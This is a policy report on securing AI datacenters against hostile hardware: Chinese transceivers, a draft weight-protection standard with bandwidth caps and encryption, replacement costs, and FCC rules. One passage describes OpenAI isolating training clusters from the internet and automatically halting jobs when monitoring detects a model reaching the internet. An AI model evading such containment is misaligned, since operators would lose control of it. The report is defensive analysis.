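A switch could probably use the addresses, sizes and timing of encrypted packets to recognise training steps and the moments when servers save a copy of the model. Constant dummy traffic would hide the pattern but take up network capacity. The pattern is of little use to a spy who can't receive it from inside an air gap. It is more exposed between sites, so the draft requires hardened, alarmed conduits for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if the traffic is already encrypted.

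Encryption also does not keep the network running. Guo and Tomlinson recommend software that works around faulty equipment and saves progress often. These measures help against sabotage for the same reason they help against ordinary breakdowns, unless too many parts fail at once.

The endpoints are the hardest part to secure because data has to be readable there. A compromised management controller can take over the server around an AI processor, and with today's products that may be enough to threaten the weights. In the draft's design, the AI processor would refuse the server access to its memory whatever the server's software requested. Thiergart and colleagues worry that a compromised server could still leak data by combining operations that were each approved individually. They suggest having the processor's firmware check the sequence of operations, or approving a whole workload as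 one fixed program, but they list whether these are feasible as an open question.

The security of the whole design then depends on the AI processor. The draft acknowledges that someone who alters the chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. An operator using this design has to trust far fewer companies, mostly American chip designers and the Taiwanese factories that supply them, but a failure at one of them would be much worse than a bad batch of transceivers.

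Physical attack is another gap, because the makers of commercial AI processors exclude it from the threats they promise to stop, according to Thiergart and colleagues. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers broke the protections of Intel's and AMD's confidential computing. Guards and locked racks can keep most intruders away from the hardware, but the company that built a server board had physical access to it before it reached the datacenter. An operator that distrusts its board maker should therefore be slower to rely on confidential computing than one that distrusts its transceiver maker.

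### Two terabytes through a narrow path

The draft has a fallback in case these protections fail. It requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that copying the weights takes too long to be practical even if nobody notices the theft. The calculation is

time = size of the data in bits ÷ speed of the path in bits per second

Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits. Sending them over a path limited to one megabit a second takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

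The 185-day estimate assumes that a terabyte is a trillion bytes, that the limited path is the only way out, and that the thief uses all of it day and night. If legitimate traffic took up 90% of the path, stealing the weights would take about five years. Two terabytes is about the size of a model with a trillion parameters (learned numbers) stored at 16 bits each, but developers often run models at 4 or 8 bits with modest loss of quality, and these smaller copies could be stolen faster. An operator should therefore set the limit based on the smallest useful copy of the model.

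| Data | Size | Time at 1 megabit a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same model at 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 67 minutes |
| An open model with 397 billion parameters at 8 bits | About 400 gigabytes | 37 days | 53 minutes |
| An open model with 229 billion parameters at 4 bits | About 115 gigabytes | 11 days | 15 minutes |
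| Research notes | 1 megabyte | 8 seconds | 8 milliseconds |

The two open models that Asad and Grunseid used in their tests are probably smaller than the largest private models, and would leak out in weeks at one megabit a second. The draft leaves each organisation to set the limit to suit its model and its attackers.

The last row shows the method's main weakness, since an important research secret can be a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out in the 2025 talk. The draft concedes that its approach works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the datacenter.

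Limiting outbound bandwidth also makes the boundary easier to monitor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring tools may be infeasible at the speeds of AI networks. At one megabit a second, an enclave sends out less than 11 gigabytes a day, so an operator could store a copy of it all and search it later.

Limited to one megabit (125,000 bytes) a second, the enclave can't serve many people. If a token takes up about five bytes and a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, the limit allows roughly 500 simultaneous answers, which could be enough for a research team but not for a public chatbot. To fit more answers within the limit, the draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from them and combining results before they leave.

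The device that enforces the limit has to be trustworthy. If the limit were a setting on a switch, a compromised switch could change it. A simple device that physically can't exceed the limit would be safer. It could use small, old-fashioned chips, so it would be one of the few parts that a laboratory could examine thoroughly. The limit also has to cover every path. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways at some high-security datacenters, but a forgotten management connection at one gigabit a second would undo the benefit.

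### Buying from several makers

Two of the six confirmed supply-chain cases, Crypto AG and Juniper, involved devices that encrypt messages between sites. The draft relies on the same kind of device for its links between facilities, so it requires two in a row from different suppliers, which the NSA calls the Rule of Two. The first device encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result, so an attacker has to defeat both.

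Suppose there is a 5% chance that a given state has compromised each of two devices. If those chances are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that it has compromised both. But the draft defines different suppliers as different companies, so two brands built around the same encryption chip would seem to qualify. An additional 1% chance of a flaw in a shared component that exposed both devices would raise the total to about 1.25%, five times as high. The buyer therefore needs to know what components each device contains as well as who sells it.

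A second device also makes the link less reliable because, for security, an encryption device has to block traffic when it breaks down. If each device were out of service 0.1% of the time, the link would be down about 0.2% of the time. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to add backups, or whether even several devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from a capable state.

The purpose of buying transceivers from several makers is to keep the cluster running. The draft recommends varied suppliers for critical parts where feasible but doesn't explain how to arrange the parts, which affects how many connections survive a failure. Suppose a third of a cluster's modules come from one maker and all of them fail on the same day. If staff had installed the modules at random, a route with eight transceivers would survive only if none came from that maker, a chance of (2/3)⁸, or about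 4%. Other routes might still work, but many servers would lose their only connection.

A better arrangement gives each server two network cards, each connected to a separate set of switches, and uses a different maker's modules in each set. If one maker's modules all failed, every server would keep half its network capacity. Staff can still shuffle modules at random within each set, which makes it harder for an attacker to get a tampered module onto a particular link.

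The makers also have to be independent of one another. Innolight and Eoptolink are separate companies, but the Chinese government could direct both, so for this purpose they count as one supplier. Using several makers helps keep the network available, but secrecy still depends on encryption, because on an unencrypted network a second maker is another company that might spy.

### Where practice stands

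Some developers have begun to disconnect their training clusters from the internet, though for a different reason. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that OpenAI had done so after a series of safety incidents. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training runs with no live internet access, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a halt order can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds.

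OpenAI presents running a cluster without internet access as a way to contain its own models. This would also remove the easiest way for a hostile switch or network card to send out data it had collected. But it is not an air gap, because the cluster may still connect to the developer's other networks, and those may connect to the outside.

The draft's other requirements will take longer to meet. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated, without official figures, that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Work on standards has picked up since then, and NIST (2026) listed the SL5 draft on a workshop programme beside a RAND standard for SL3. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to speed up progress. The AI processors may take longest, because designers have to build in the security features before a chip goes into production. Thiergart and colleagues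 don't know whether processors that meet their requirements will be available in time.

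## What would replacing rival-made hardware cost?

An operator can buy hardware from another supplier instead of designing around a rival's. Governments have already forced telephone companies to replace Huawei's equipment, so there is some record of what this costs.

### Removing Huawei

In 2020 the US Congress told the FCC to help small carriers remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress first provided about $1.9 billion, according to 观察者网's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the transceiver proposal. The carriers then asked for about $5.6 billion. The FCC reviewed their claims and approved $4.98 billion, so the initial funding covered less than 40% of the approved costs. Congress didn't close the gap until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow another $3.08 billion. Many carriers had fallen behind schedule by then, and the FCC kept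 extending their deadlines.

The old equipment was probably worth much less than that. Cignal AI (2026) estimates that carriers deployed only about $150 million of Huawei equipment in the United States. If that's roughly right, replacement cost about 30 times as much as the original equipment. The comparison is loose, because the $4.98 billion also covers ZTE's equipment and Cignal AI doesn't explain its estimate. But replacement is expensive even when the old equipment was cheap, because a carrier that changes supplier has to send crews up towers and often run two networks side by side.

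Britain acted in stages, so it's possible to see what each one was expected to add. In January 2020 the government capped Huawei's share of 5G networks. In July it banned new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year, and told operators to remove whatever they had installed by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, gave Parliament these estimates:

| Step | Added cost | Added delay to 5G |
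|---|---|---|
| Cap on Huawei's share | Up to £1 billion | A year |
| Ban on new purchases | Up to £500 million | Another year |
| Removal by 2027 | Hundreds of millions of pounds | Some further delay |
| Total | Up to £2 billion | Two to three years |

These were forecasts, and it's hard to separate what operators spent on replacement from what they spent on normal upgrades. BT missed an end-of-2023 deadline to remove Huawei equipment from its core network, where some 2G and 3G services still depended on it.

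Datacenters would avoid most of the labour costs, since plug-in modules are quick to swap. They would have more trouble finding replacements than British and American carriers did. The carriers could turn to Ericsson and Nokia, which already made similar equipment in large quantities, but no transceiver maker outside China is anywhere near as big as Innolight.

### Who else could make the modules?

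Innolight had $2.6 billion of datacom revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and Eoptolink had $1.1 billion, according to Cignal AI. Applied Optoelectronics, an American maker, had $81 million, so it would have to grow more than thirtyfold to match Innolight. Coherent is much larger, with about 17% of module revenue in 2025 by Counterpoint Research's estimate, but some of its factories are in China. Lumentum had about 6%. It had left the module business and only recently returned by buying Cloud Light.

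Contract manufacturers could take on some of the work. The largest candidate is Fabrinet, which already builds modules for NVIDIA and others, but it has said that shortages are holding its shipments below demand. Cignal AI thinks Fabrinet would need years to replace the Chinese leaders. Assembling and testing modules in bulk would be harder to replace than laser production, since most high-end lasers come from outside China and their makers are already adding capacity.

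Counterpoint says that Coherent and Lumentum lack the cleanrooms, automated packaging and production yields to fully replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months, and it gives no date by which they could. *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a guide from the parts distributor Fusion Worldwide, turns this into a more optimistic estimate that Western suppliers would be ready in 12 to 24 months.

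The supply of optical modules is tight even without a ban. McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* forecasts that production of 800-gigabit modules will fall 40 to 60% short of demand through 2027, and that production of 1.6-terabit modules will fall 30 to 40% short through 2029. Those figures may be too high, because buyers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need. Newswav's *From optical modules to chips* reports that Chinese makers have cut delivery times from 12 weeks to eight or fewer, which would be surprising if supply were that far short of demand. But it also reports that China's average export price rose 23% in March 2026.

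A ban would free up some Western modules for American operators, because buyers in other countries could switch to Chinese ones. But the foreign market available for this swap is fairly small, since Cignal AI estimates that over 60% of Innolight's business is with the largest American cloud companies.

New factories will probably also be outside the United States. TrendForce finds that American companies are expanding by outsourcing to Southeast Asia, according to I-Connect007's *AI Interconnect Boom Drives Southeast Asia Outsourcing Expansion*. One of the two equipment vendors that spoke to Fierce Network said nobody makes transceivers in the United States at any volume. Both thought that setting up a domestic operation in a rush would take two to three years, and that moving the whole supply chain would take perhaps five to ten.

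### Warnings, and the case for acting anyway

Analysts at Dell'Oro Group gave similar warnings in August. Sameh Boujelbene said it wasn't clear that suppliers outside China could fully replace Chinese capacity in the near term. Jimmy Yu called it "a terrible time to limit access to components in data centers" and expected prices to rise sharply for buyers well beyond the big cloud companies (Fierce Network, *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*).

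On 13 August the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group for technology companies, asked the FCC in a letter to leave transceivers off the Covered List. ITI's John Miller later said a ban could "arguably grind" the datacenter buildout to a halt, because many cloud companies have already bought AI processors that would sit idle without modules to connect them. According to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), Microsoft and other companies made the same case to White House officials. CCIA (2026), another trade group, told the FCC in September that its wider Covered List rules could add significant costs without matching security benefits.

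These groups represent companies that buy the modules, so we would expect them to object. But Cignal AI, Counterpoint and the ban's supporters largely agree with them about capacity. Miller's "halt" is harder to defend because the proposal, as reported, covers only new models. Operators could keep buying models the FCC has already authorised, so a halt would require a ban on everything Chinese makers sell.

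The Foundation for American Innovation wants to reduce dependence on Chinese modules, though it accepts, according to AsiaOne, that Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace the Chinese vendors. Its paper *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* argues that this dependence gives Beijing leverage. Innolight and Eoptolink supply most of the fast modules in American datacenters, and power companies and telephone networks use transceivers too. If Beijing cut off deliveries, American operators would face the same shortage that the industry fears from a ban, but without warning and at a time of Beijing's choosing. Each new datacenter filled with Chinese modules adds to that leverage.

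Beijing probably wouldn't cut off supplies lightly, because doing so could ruin the Chinese companies that sell them. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that Innolight earned 87% of its 2024 revenue outside China and Eoptolink 78%, mostly in North America. But China accepted losses for its own exporters when it restricted rare earths in 2025, so it might accept such losses again in a serious crisis.

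Factories are expensive and Chinese makers are cheaper, so a Western company has little reason to build enough capacity to replace them unless it expects buyers to pay more. Cignal AI says contract manufacturers would benefit from a ban only if they could trust Washington not to reverse it six months later. The vendors who spoke to Fierce wanted subsidies and guaranteed demand, and pointed to the federal broadband programme, which requires recipients to buy some American-made equipment. All this favours a delayed but lasting rule over an immediate one that might be reversed.

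### The bill for 100,000 processors

The cost of avoiding Chinese modules in a new cluster has two main terms:

extra cost = modules × price premium + idle processors × value of a processor-hour × hours of delay

The number of modules depends on the network's design. If every layer of switches has full capacity, each layer adds one link per processor, with a module at each end. Clusters of 100,000 processors have typically needed three layers, which means six modules per processor, or 600,000 in total. Newer designs can use two layers and four modules per processor, and short copper links reduce the number further. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a figure of nearly 18,500 modules for a GB200 cluster but doesn't give the number of processors. At four modules each, that would mean about 4,600 processors, or 64 racks of 72, which is a plausible size.

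The average price has to be estimated from market totals. KrASIA's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech* reports that TrendForce projects $26 billion in AI transceiver sales in 2026. Caixin Global (2026) gives expected shipments of more than 63 million that year, which implies about $410 each. Cignal AI's first-quarter figures, $7.7 billion in revenue and almost 20 million fast modules, give about $385, although the revenue includes slower modules and other components. So $400 is a reasonable average, though the newest modules cost considerably more.

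One vendor told Fierce that customers expect to pay 5 to 7% extra for American-made gear, while manufacturers expect to charge about 25% extra. Manufacturers presumably know their costs better, so this estimate uses 25%, or $100 a module.

Assuming a processor-hour is worth $2, roughly what an older NVIDIA H100 has rented for, 100,000 idle processors cost $4.8 million a day. Counterpoint warns of delays of several quarters, so the longer delay considered here is half a year.

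| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese modules | 600,000 × $400 | $240 million |
| Premium for non-Chinese modules | 600,000 × $100 | $60 million |
| One month of idle processors | 30 days × $4.8 million | $144 million |
| Half a year of idle processors | 182 days × $4.8 million | About $870 million |

Delay is the main cost of replacement. The whole premium equals the cost of leaving the processors idle for 12.5 days. A shortage that doubled the price of every module would add $240 million, or 50 days' worth. Even if modules cost $1,000 each and a processor-hour were worth only $1, the premium would be $150 million, equal to about two months of delay, still much less than half a year.

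The half-year figure is probably too high, because a real operator would install the modules it had and start using that part of the cluster. But if only a tenth of the processors sat idle for half a year, the delay would still cost about $87 million, more than the premium. The operator may also earn some of the lost income later, though its processors will be closer to obsolete by then.

### Four ways to spend the money

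*Replacing everything* would mean pulling working modules out of running clusters. For a cluster of 100,000 processors that had used only Chinese modules, the new ones would cost about $300 million. At two minutes each, the swaps would take 20,000 hours of work, but that labour would cost far less than the modules. The larger problem is that Western modules used as replacements would be unavailable to new datacenters. The reported proposal wouldn't require replacement, since putting equipment on the Covered List blocks new authorisations without ordering anyone to remove what they own.

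*Replacing modules only at the most sensitive sites* would be much easier to supply. Innolight and Eoptolink have over 60% of the market for modules of 800 gigabits and above, according to Caixin Global, so non-Chinese makers perhaps supply a third of the 63 million a year, or 21 million. One cluster that needs 600,000 modules would take about 3% of those. A bill that four senators introduced in September takes this approach. Alper (2026), in *US lawmakers aim to keep China’s datacenter tech out of sensitive government*, reports that it would bar the two companies' transceivers from sensitive federal systems and give the government five years to comply. The bill would miss most sites that hold the best model weights, because private companies run them.

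*Changing new purchases only* could cost $60 million a cluster or many times that, depending on what counts as new. Cignal AI expects a broad definition to include revisions and cheaper versions of today's 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules. Fusion Worldwide, which sells modules and may gain from worried buyers, says new models replace old ones about every 18 months. Under that definition, old models would therefore run out before Western suppliers were ready, and idle processors would account for most of the cost.

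The narrower version now under discussion would cover only modules that handle 3.2 terabits a second, four times the speed of an 800-gigabit module. Morgan Stanley expects production of these modules to ramp up in 2028 and installation to become widespread in 2029, according to AsiaOne. That schedule just about allows the two to three years that the vendors cited by Fierce need for a rushed operation. Innolight would lose the most, as Cignal AI expects it to be a leading maker of these modules. Operators could keep today's Chinese modules and install more of them for years.

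*Keeping the parts and adding safeguards* is cheapest if the transceivers are the only concern. Encrypting at the switch ports or network cards hides the data from every transceiver and barely slows the network, and Cignal AI says many of the largest cloud companies specify such encryption anyway. A reserve of 30,000 transceivers, 5% of the cluster's total, would cost about $12 million and last five years if 1% of the cluster's transceivers failed each year.

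Safeguards become expensive when the operator also distrusts switches and servers. If protecting data inside the AI processors slows training by the 10 to 13% that Asad and Grunseid measured, a cluster of this size loses $175 million to $230 million worth of processor time a year. That's about three or four times the one-off premium for Western modules, but this safeguard also protects against flaws in Western switches and servers, and a site that aims for SL5 needs it whoever makes the transceivers.

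For most commercial datacenters, encrypting traffic and gradually shifting new purchases to other suppliers looks like better value than removing installed hardware. Full replacement makes most sense at the few sites where a coordinated failure would be a national emergency, and those sites could get their modules without waiting for new factories.

### What the money buys

Buying Western-branded modules doesn't necessarily replace rival-made hardware. NVIDIA doesn't make its own optics, and Fusion Worldwide, citing Counterpoint, says Innolight and Eoptolink supply about 60% of NVIDIA's 800-gigabit modules. An operator that switched from Innolight's modules to NVIDIA's could pay more for the same product.

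A module that a Western company designed, programmed and assembled outside China reduces the risk of compromise more than the risk of a supply cut-off, because its lasers still need indium phosphide. China controls roughly 70% of the world's refined indium, according to Fusion Worldwide, and has required export permits for indium phosphide since 2025. The American company AXT makes its indium phosphide wafers in Beijing and has had to wait for Chinese permits before shipping them abroad. *Command of the Interconnect* (Amoah, Matisek and Bazilian, 2026) describes indium phosphide as a strategic chokepoint that few policymakers recognise.

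Replacement could worsen the shortage for a while if China retaliated by restricting exports. China's embassy told Reuters that Beijing would respond to any measure that materially harmed its interests. TrendForce warns, according to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007, that tighter limits on indium phosphide wafer exports would widen the shortage. Western makers would then be short of laser material just as American customers needed them to expand production. Cignal AI says China could also withhold optical isolators, small parts that stop light reflecting back into the laser.

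Sources disagree on how much the lasers themselves depend on China. One vendor quoted by Fierce said most lasers "come through China", while Cignal AI and Counterpoint say high-end lasers come mainly from American and Japanese companies. Both claims may be right if the vendor meant ordinary lasers, or lasers that pass through Chinese factories for packaging.

It's better to depend on China for indium phosphide wafers than for finished modules. Japanese companies also make the wafers, and a laser factory can store months of supply in a small space. Losing the modules would stop new clusters within weeks, while a cut in wafer supplies would affect datacenters gradually.

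### Optics built into the switch

Co-packaged optics, which put the light-making parts inside the switch, could reduce the number of modules needed. In the three-layer cluster above, five of every six modules plug into switches, and the sixth plugs into a network card. If every switch had built-in optics, the cluster would need 100,000 ordinary modules instead of 600,000. Most of the remaining work would move from module assembly, where Chinese companies are strongest, to chip packaging, where Taiwan's TSMC leads.

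KrASIA reports that the technology may reach a tipping point this year as NVIDIA and others start selling it. Coherent announced a platform for it in September 2026, including parts for optics that sit near the switch chip instead of right beside it, according to Semiconductor Today's *Coherent launches PhotonLink integrated optics platform for AI infrastructure*. The technology gives Western companies a chance to compete in a market that Innolight doesn't already dominate.

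Switching to built-in optics wouldn't eliminate Chinese suppliers. Many of these designs keep the lasers in a separate plug-in unit because lasers fail more often than the other parts. Cignal AI expects a ban on new models to affect the units assembled in China, and TrendForce thinks restrictions could also reach built-in optics and the switches that contain them. The lasers need indium phosphide whether they are built in or in a separate unit.

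If a rival makes the built-in optics, staff can't move them between links or keep cheap spares from another maker. An operator would therefore have to settle who makes the optics before buying the switch.

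## What have governments decided?

The Covered List is the FCC's list of communications equipment judged an unacceptable security risk. The United States could legally use it to keep new Chinese transceivers out of its datacenters, but hadn't done so by early December 2026. China restricts American chips on similar grounds, and the European Union is considering its own rules.

### How the Covered List works

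The FCC has power over transceivers because their fast electronics give off radio energy, even though the data travels as light. According to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), virtually every product that emits radio energy, on purpose or not, needs the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. Equipment on the Covered List can't get a new authorisation, so new models of it can't be imported or sold there.

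The FCC publishes the list but can add to it only when Congress or a national security body in the executive branch finds an unacceptable risk. Chris McGuire, the analyst who wanted transceivers treated as a threat, also asked the FCC to list the Chinese chipmakers that Congress has barred from government purchasing. The FCC replied that it had no authority to do so.

The first entries, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since December 2025 the list has also covered whole categories of foreign-made products, whoever makes them. Drones came first, then consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that these entries do not name a country but that most observers take them to be aimed at China. A maker can ask the Pentagon or,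 for most categories, the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption, and must present a plan for moving production to the United States. American brands need exemptions too, and in September the FCC (2026) listed Netgear, SpaceX and Amazon's eero among the companies with exempted routers.

After a listing, companies can generally keep importing and selling models that the FCC had already authorised, and customers can keep using them, but even a variant of such a model needs a new authorisation. However, the FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026), a notice of 26 June, stopped imports and sales of previously authorised models that the commission had listed in 2024 or earlier. The commission had proposed this only three months before.

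People who own the equipment may still use it because the FCC only limited the old authorisations. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), from a think tank that supports the ban, wrongly describes them as revoked. Small security installers told the commission that they held up to $500,000 of Hikvision stock. The FCC gave more weight to security, and also accepted that buyers had found alternatives since the original listing. It would have trouble arguing that transceiver buyers have done the same.

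A listing can also hinder security fixes. Rules from 2025 would have barred makers of listed equipment from sending software updates to models already authorised, but the FCC has waived this for drones and routers until 2029. Without a similar waiver, a transceiver listing might leave operators unable to fix known firmware flaws in modules they already own.

### The July order on components

Previously, a camera containing a Huawei chip could get an FCC authorisation as long as another company made the camera. The FCC closed this gap on 22 July 2026 with order FCC 26-50. If the FCC's Covered List would bar a device made entirely by a named company, it now also bars the device when another company makes it with a logic-bearing component from the named company.

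The FCC reasoned that software protections depend on the hardware beneath them, so a company that makes an important chip in a device has much the same opportunity to tamper as a company that makes the whole device. It also argued that device makers should pay to check their suppliers, because the people who buy the devices can't inspect them. This argument is persuasive for home cameras but less so for a cloud company that orders modules in huge numbers and could demand a parts list, though few buyers seem to have one.

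The FCC defined a logic-bearing component as nearly any part that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second. It chose 9,000 because its powers over radio interference start at that frequency. Trade groups had complained that the term was vague. The final definition is fairly clear, but it covers almost everything with a chip, including every standard transceiver and probably any battery with a management chip, though not a plain battery.

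The order is much narrower about whose components it covers, applying only to companies named on the list and their subsidiaries and affiliates. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute wanted it to reach any company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, which would have included every Chinese transceiver maker. The FCC declined for now, citing "minimal record evidence" and practical difficulties. The FCC also left out software and firmware, which is a significant gap because attackers changed only code in half of the confirmed supply-chain cases.

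The rule took effect on 13 October. Nine days later the FCC blocked its first two products, a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter, both with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, reports that the agency pointed to HiSilicon's marketing of its chips for surveillance, including face detection. FCC chairman Brendan Carr called such devices "an obvious and unacceptable risk". Smalley's account doesn't suggest that anyone had found a hidden function in either product, and the FCC can block a product under the rule without finding one.

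Wiley's lawyers warn that manufacturers have no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban. The FCC names some subsidiaries and affiliates but says its list isn't complete. The order has changed little for AI datacenters so far because it doesn't cover Innolight or Eoptolink.

### Where the transceiver ban stands

The Pentagon acted against a transceiver maker first, adding Innolight in June 2026 to the list of Chinese military companies that Congress requires it to publish every year under Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021. The listing concerns a company's ties to the Chinese military and isn't a finding about its products, and it doesn't stop private companies from buying Innolight's modules. The defence act for 2024 bars the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies from 30 June 2026 and from buying their goods indirectly from 30 June 2027. It makes an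 exception for components, so the ban may not cover a module inside another company's switch.

Reports of an FCC ban on new Chinese models followed in early August. Hendel and Desrochers (2026) reported in *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear* that industry officials were anxious about how far it would go. The Chinese makers responded cautiously, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). Innolight said that no relevant FCC document existed, and Eoptolink said it couldn't verify the report. Neither comment addressed the security allegation. *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked the idea with much the same supply argument as the American industry.

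The July order caused confusion when it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 11 September. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) and *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) presented the final rule as sparing Chinese transceivers. Wallstreetcn's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* made a similar point, after saying that the FCC had put transceivers under the list's controls in July.

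These reports confused two separate measures. The document published in September was the July component order, which never banned Chinese transceivers as such but doesn't exempt transceivers either. A module with a Huawei chip would have trouble getting authorised today, but an Innolight module with American chips would not, because Innolight is not on the Covered List. The reported draft was a different proposal, and the publication of the component order didn't settle it.

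Transceivers were not on the Covered List of 9 September or among the categories that lawyers at Wiley gave in late October, and news outlets had reported no addition by early December. The addition under discussion has meanwhile narrowed to 3.2-terabit-per-second modules, which are not yet widely used.

On 25 September the Republican senators John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and the Democrats John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego introduced a bill to keep Innolight's and Eoptolink's transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. According to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026), the secretaries of commerce and defence could add other companies. Supporters make the sabotage argument, which is the stronger one for transceivers, saying that Beijing could use the modules to disrupt access to American AI tools and the cloud. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before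 its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Can a Chinese company refuse?

These measures all depend on a judgement about who could control a part's maker, and none requires proof that the part is compromised. The usual legal evidence for that judgement is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same year, also requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies.

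The reporting regulation that Sella Nevo described is more concrete. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws to China's industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. An honest company complies as a matter of routine, without any secret order.

In 2018 lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun told the FCC on Huawei's behalf that no Chinese law allows the government to order manufacturers to install back doors. They added that the duty to cooperate with the government covers only lawful requests and doesn't extend to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that the company would refuse such a request.

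Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered in 2019 that the lawyers had missed the point, because the written law doesn't effectively limit what the Chinese government can demand. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School argued in 2024 that Western officials read too much into Article 7, which sets out a general duty that the law itself qualifies, and that the state's power over companies doesn't come from that article.

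Clarke and Daum disagree with different people, but both their arguments suggest that the wording of the law matters less than whether a company could safely refuse the government. If so, a legal opinion or a supplier's promise offers little assurance, and China could repeal Article 7 without making its transceivers any safer to buy.

The companies' best reply is that these decisions lack technical evidence. *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reports that when the FCC acted against older models in June, Hikvision said the decision was "not based on technical evidence or findings". That is largely true of the whole list, which records judgements about companies and categories. But evidence of a planted weakness is very hard to get, as the Huawei reviews in Britain showed, so a government that waited for it might never act.

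The legal argument is also broader than American policy. It applies to every company in China, while the Covered List names only a few. It applies to a module that Innolight assembles in Thailand if engineers in China write the firmware, and it raises awkward questions about Western companies with factories or staff in China, such as Coherent.

### China's own restrictions

American law can compel companies too. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government direct American communications providers to help it collect foreigners' messages. Providers can challenge a directive in court, which is a real difference, but the hearings are usually secret and may not reassure a foreign buyer much.

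In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron, the American memory-chip maker, had failed a security review. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products but didn't publish the technical problem it said it had found. Micron estimated that around half of its sales to customers based in China were at risk. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to Chinese datacenters.

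The same regulator summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, an AI processor that NVIDIA had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator was concerned partly because members of the US Congress wanted exported chips to include location tracking. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would help hackers. The regulator published no test results to support the allegation. Much like the FCC, Chinese officials based their concern on what a rival government might require of its companies.

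In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new datacenters with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide case by case on the rest. This went further than anything the United States has done about transceivers, because it applied to equipment already installed. AI processors also handle data in readable form, so China had a stronger security reason to worry about them than the United States has to worry about transceivers. But the rule also creates customers for Chinese chipmakers, and outsiders can't tell how much of it is about security.

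### Europe's proposals

The European Union began with a 2020 "toolbox" for 5G networks, which recommended that member states restrict high-risk suppliers but left the decision to each of them. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 had imposed such restrictions. The European Commission then said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make restrictions binding through a revised Cybersecurity Act. The EU could identify countries that pose a security concern, designate high-risk suppliers linked to them, and keep those suppliers out of key equipment in 18 critical sectors. Mobile operators would have 36 months after the supplier list is published to remove those suppliers' key components. Huawei objected that the plan was based on suppliers' country of origin instead of technical evidence. The European Parliament and the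 member states must approve the proposal.

The proposal isn't aimed at transceivers, but it could cover them if the EU classified them as key equipment and their makers as high-risk. Its criteria include both the supplier's home government and the equipment's function, which the American measures mostly treat separately.

### By producer, by place or by use

A rule can depend on who made a part, where they made it or where the buyer will install it. The table shows how each kind of rule would apply to some new transceivers. The first column shows the result if the Covered List included Innolight by name, and the second if it included all foreign-made transceivers, as it does foreign-made consumer routers. The third shows the result under the Senate bill.

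| Module | Rule by producer | Rule by place | Rule by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight, assembled in Thailand | Blocked | Blocked without an exemption | Barred only from sensitive federal systems |
| The same module under an American label | Blocked, if the FCC learns who made it | Blocked without an exemption | Probably barred from the same systems |
| Coherent, assembled abroad | Allowed | Blocked without an exemption | Allowed |
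| American module with an Innolight controller | Blocked by the July order | Depends on where the maker builds it | Depends on the final wording |
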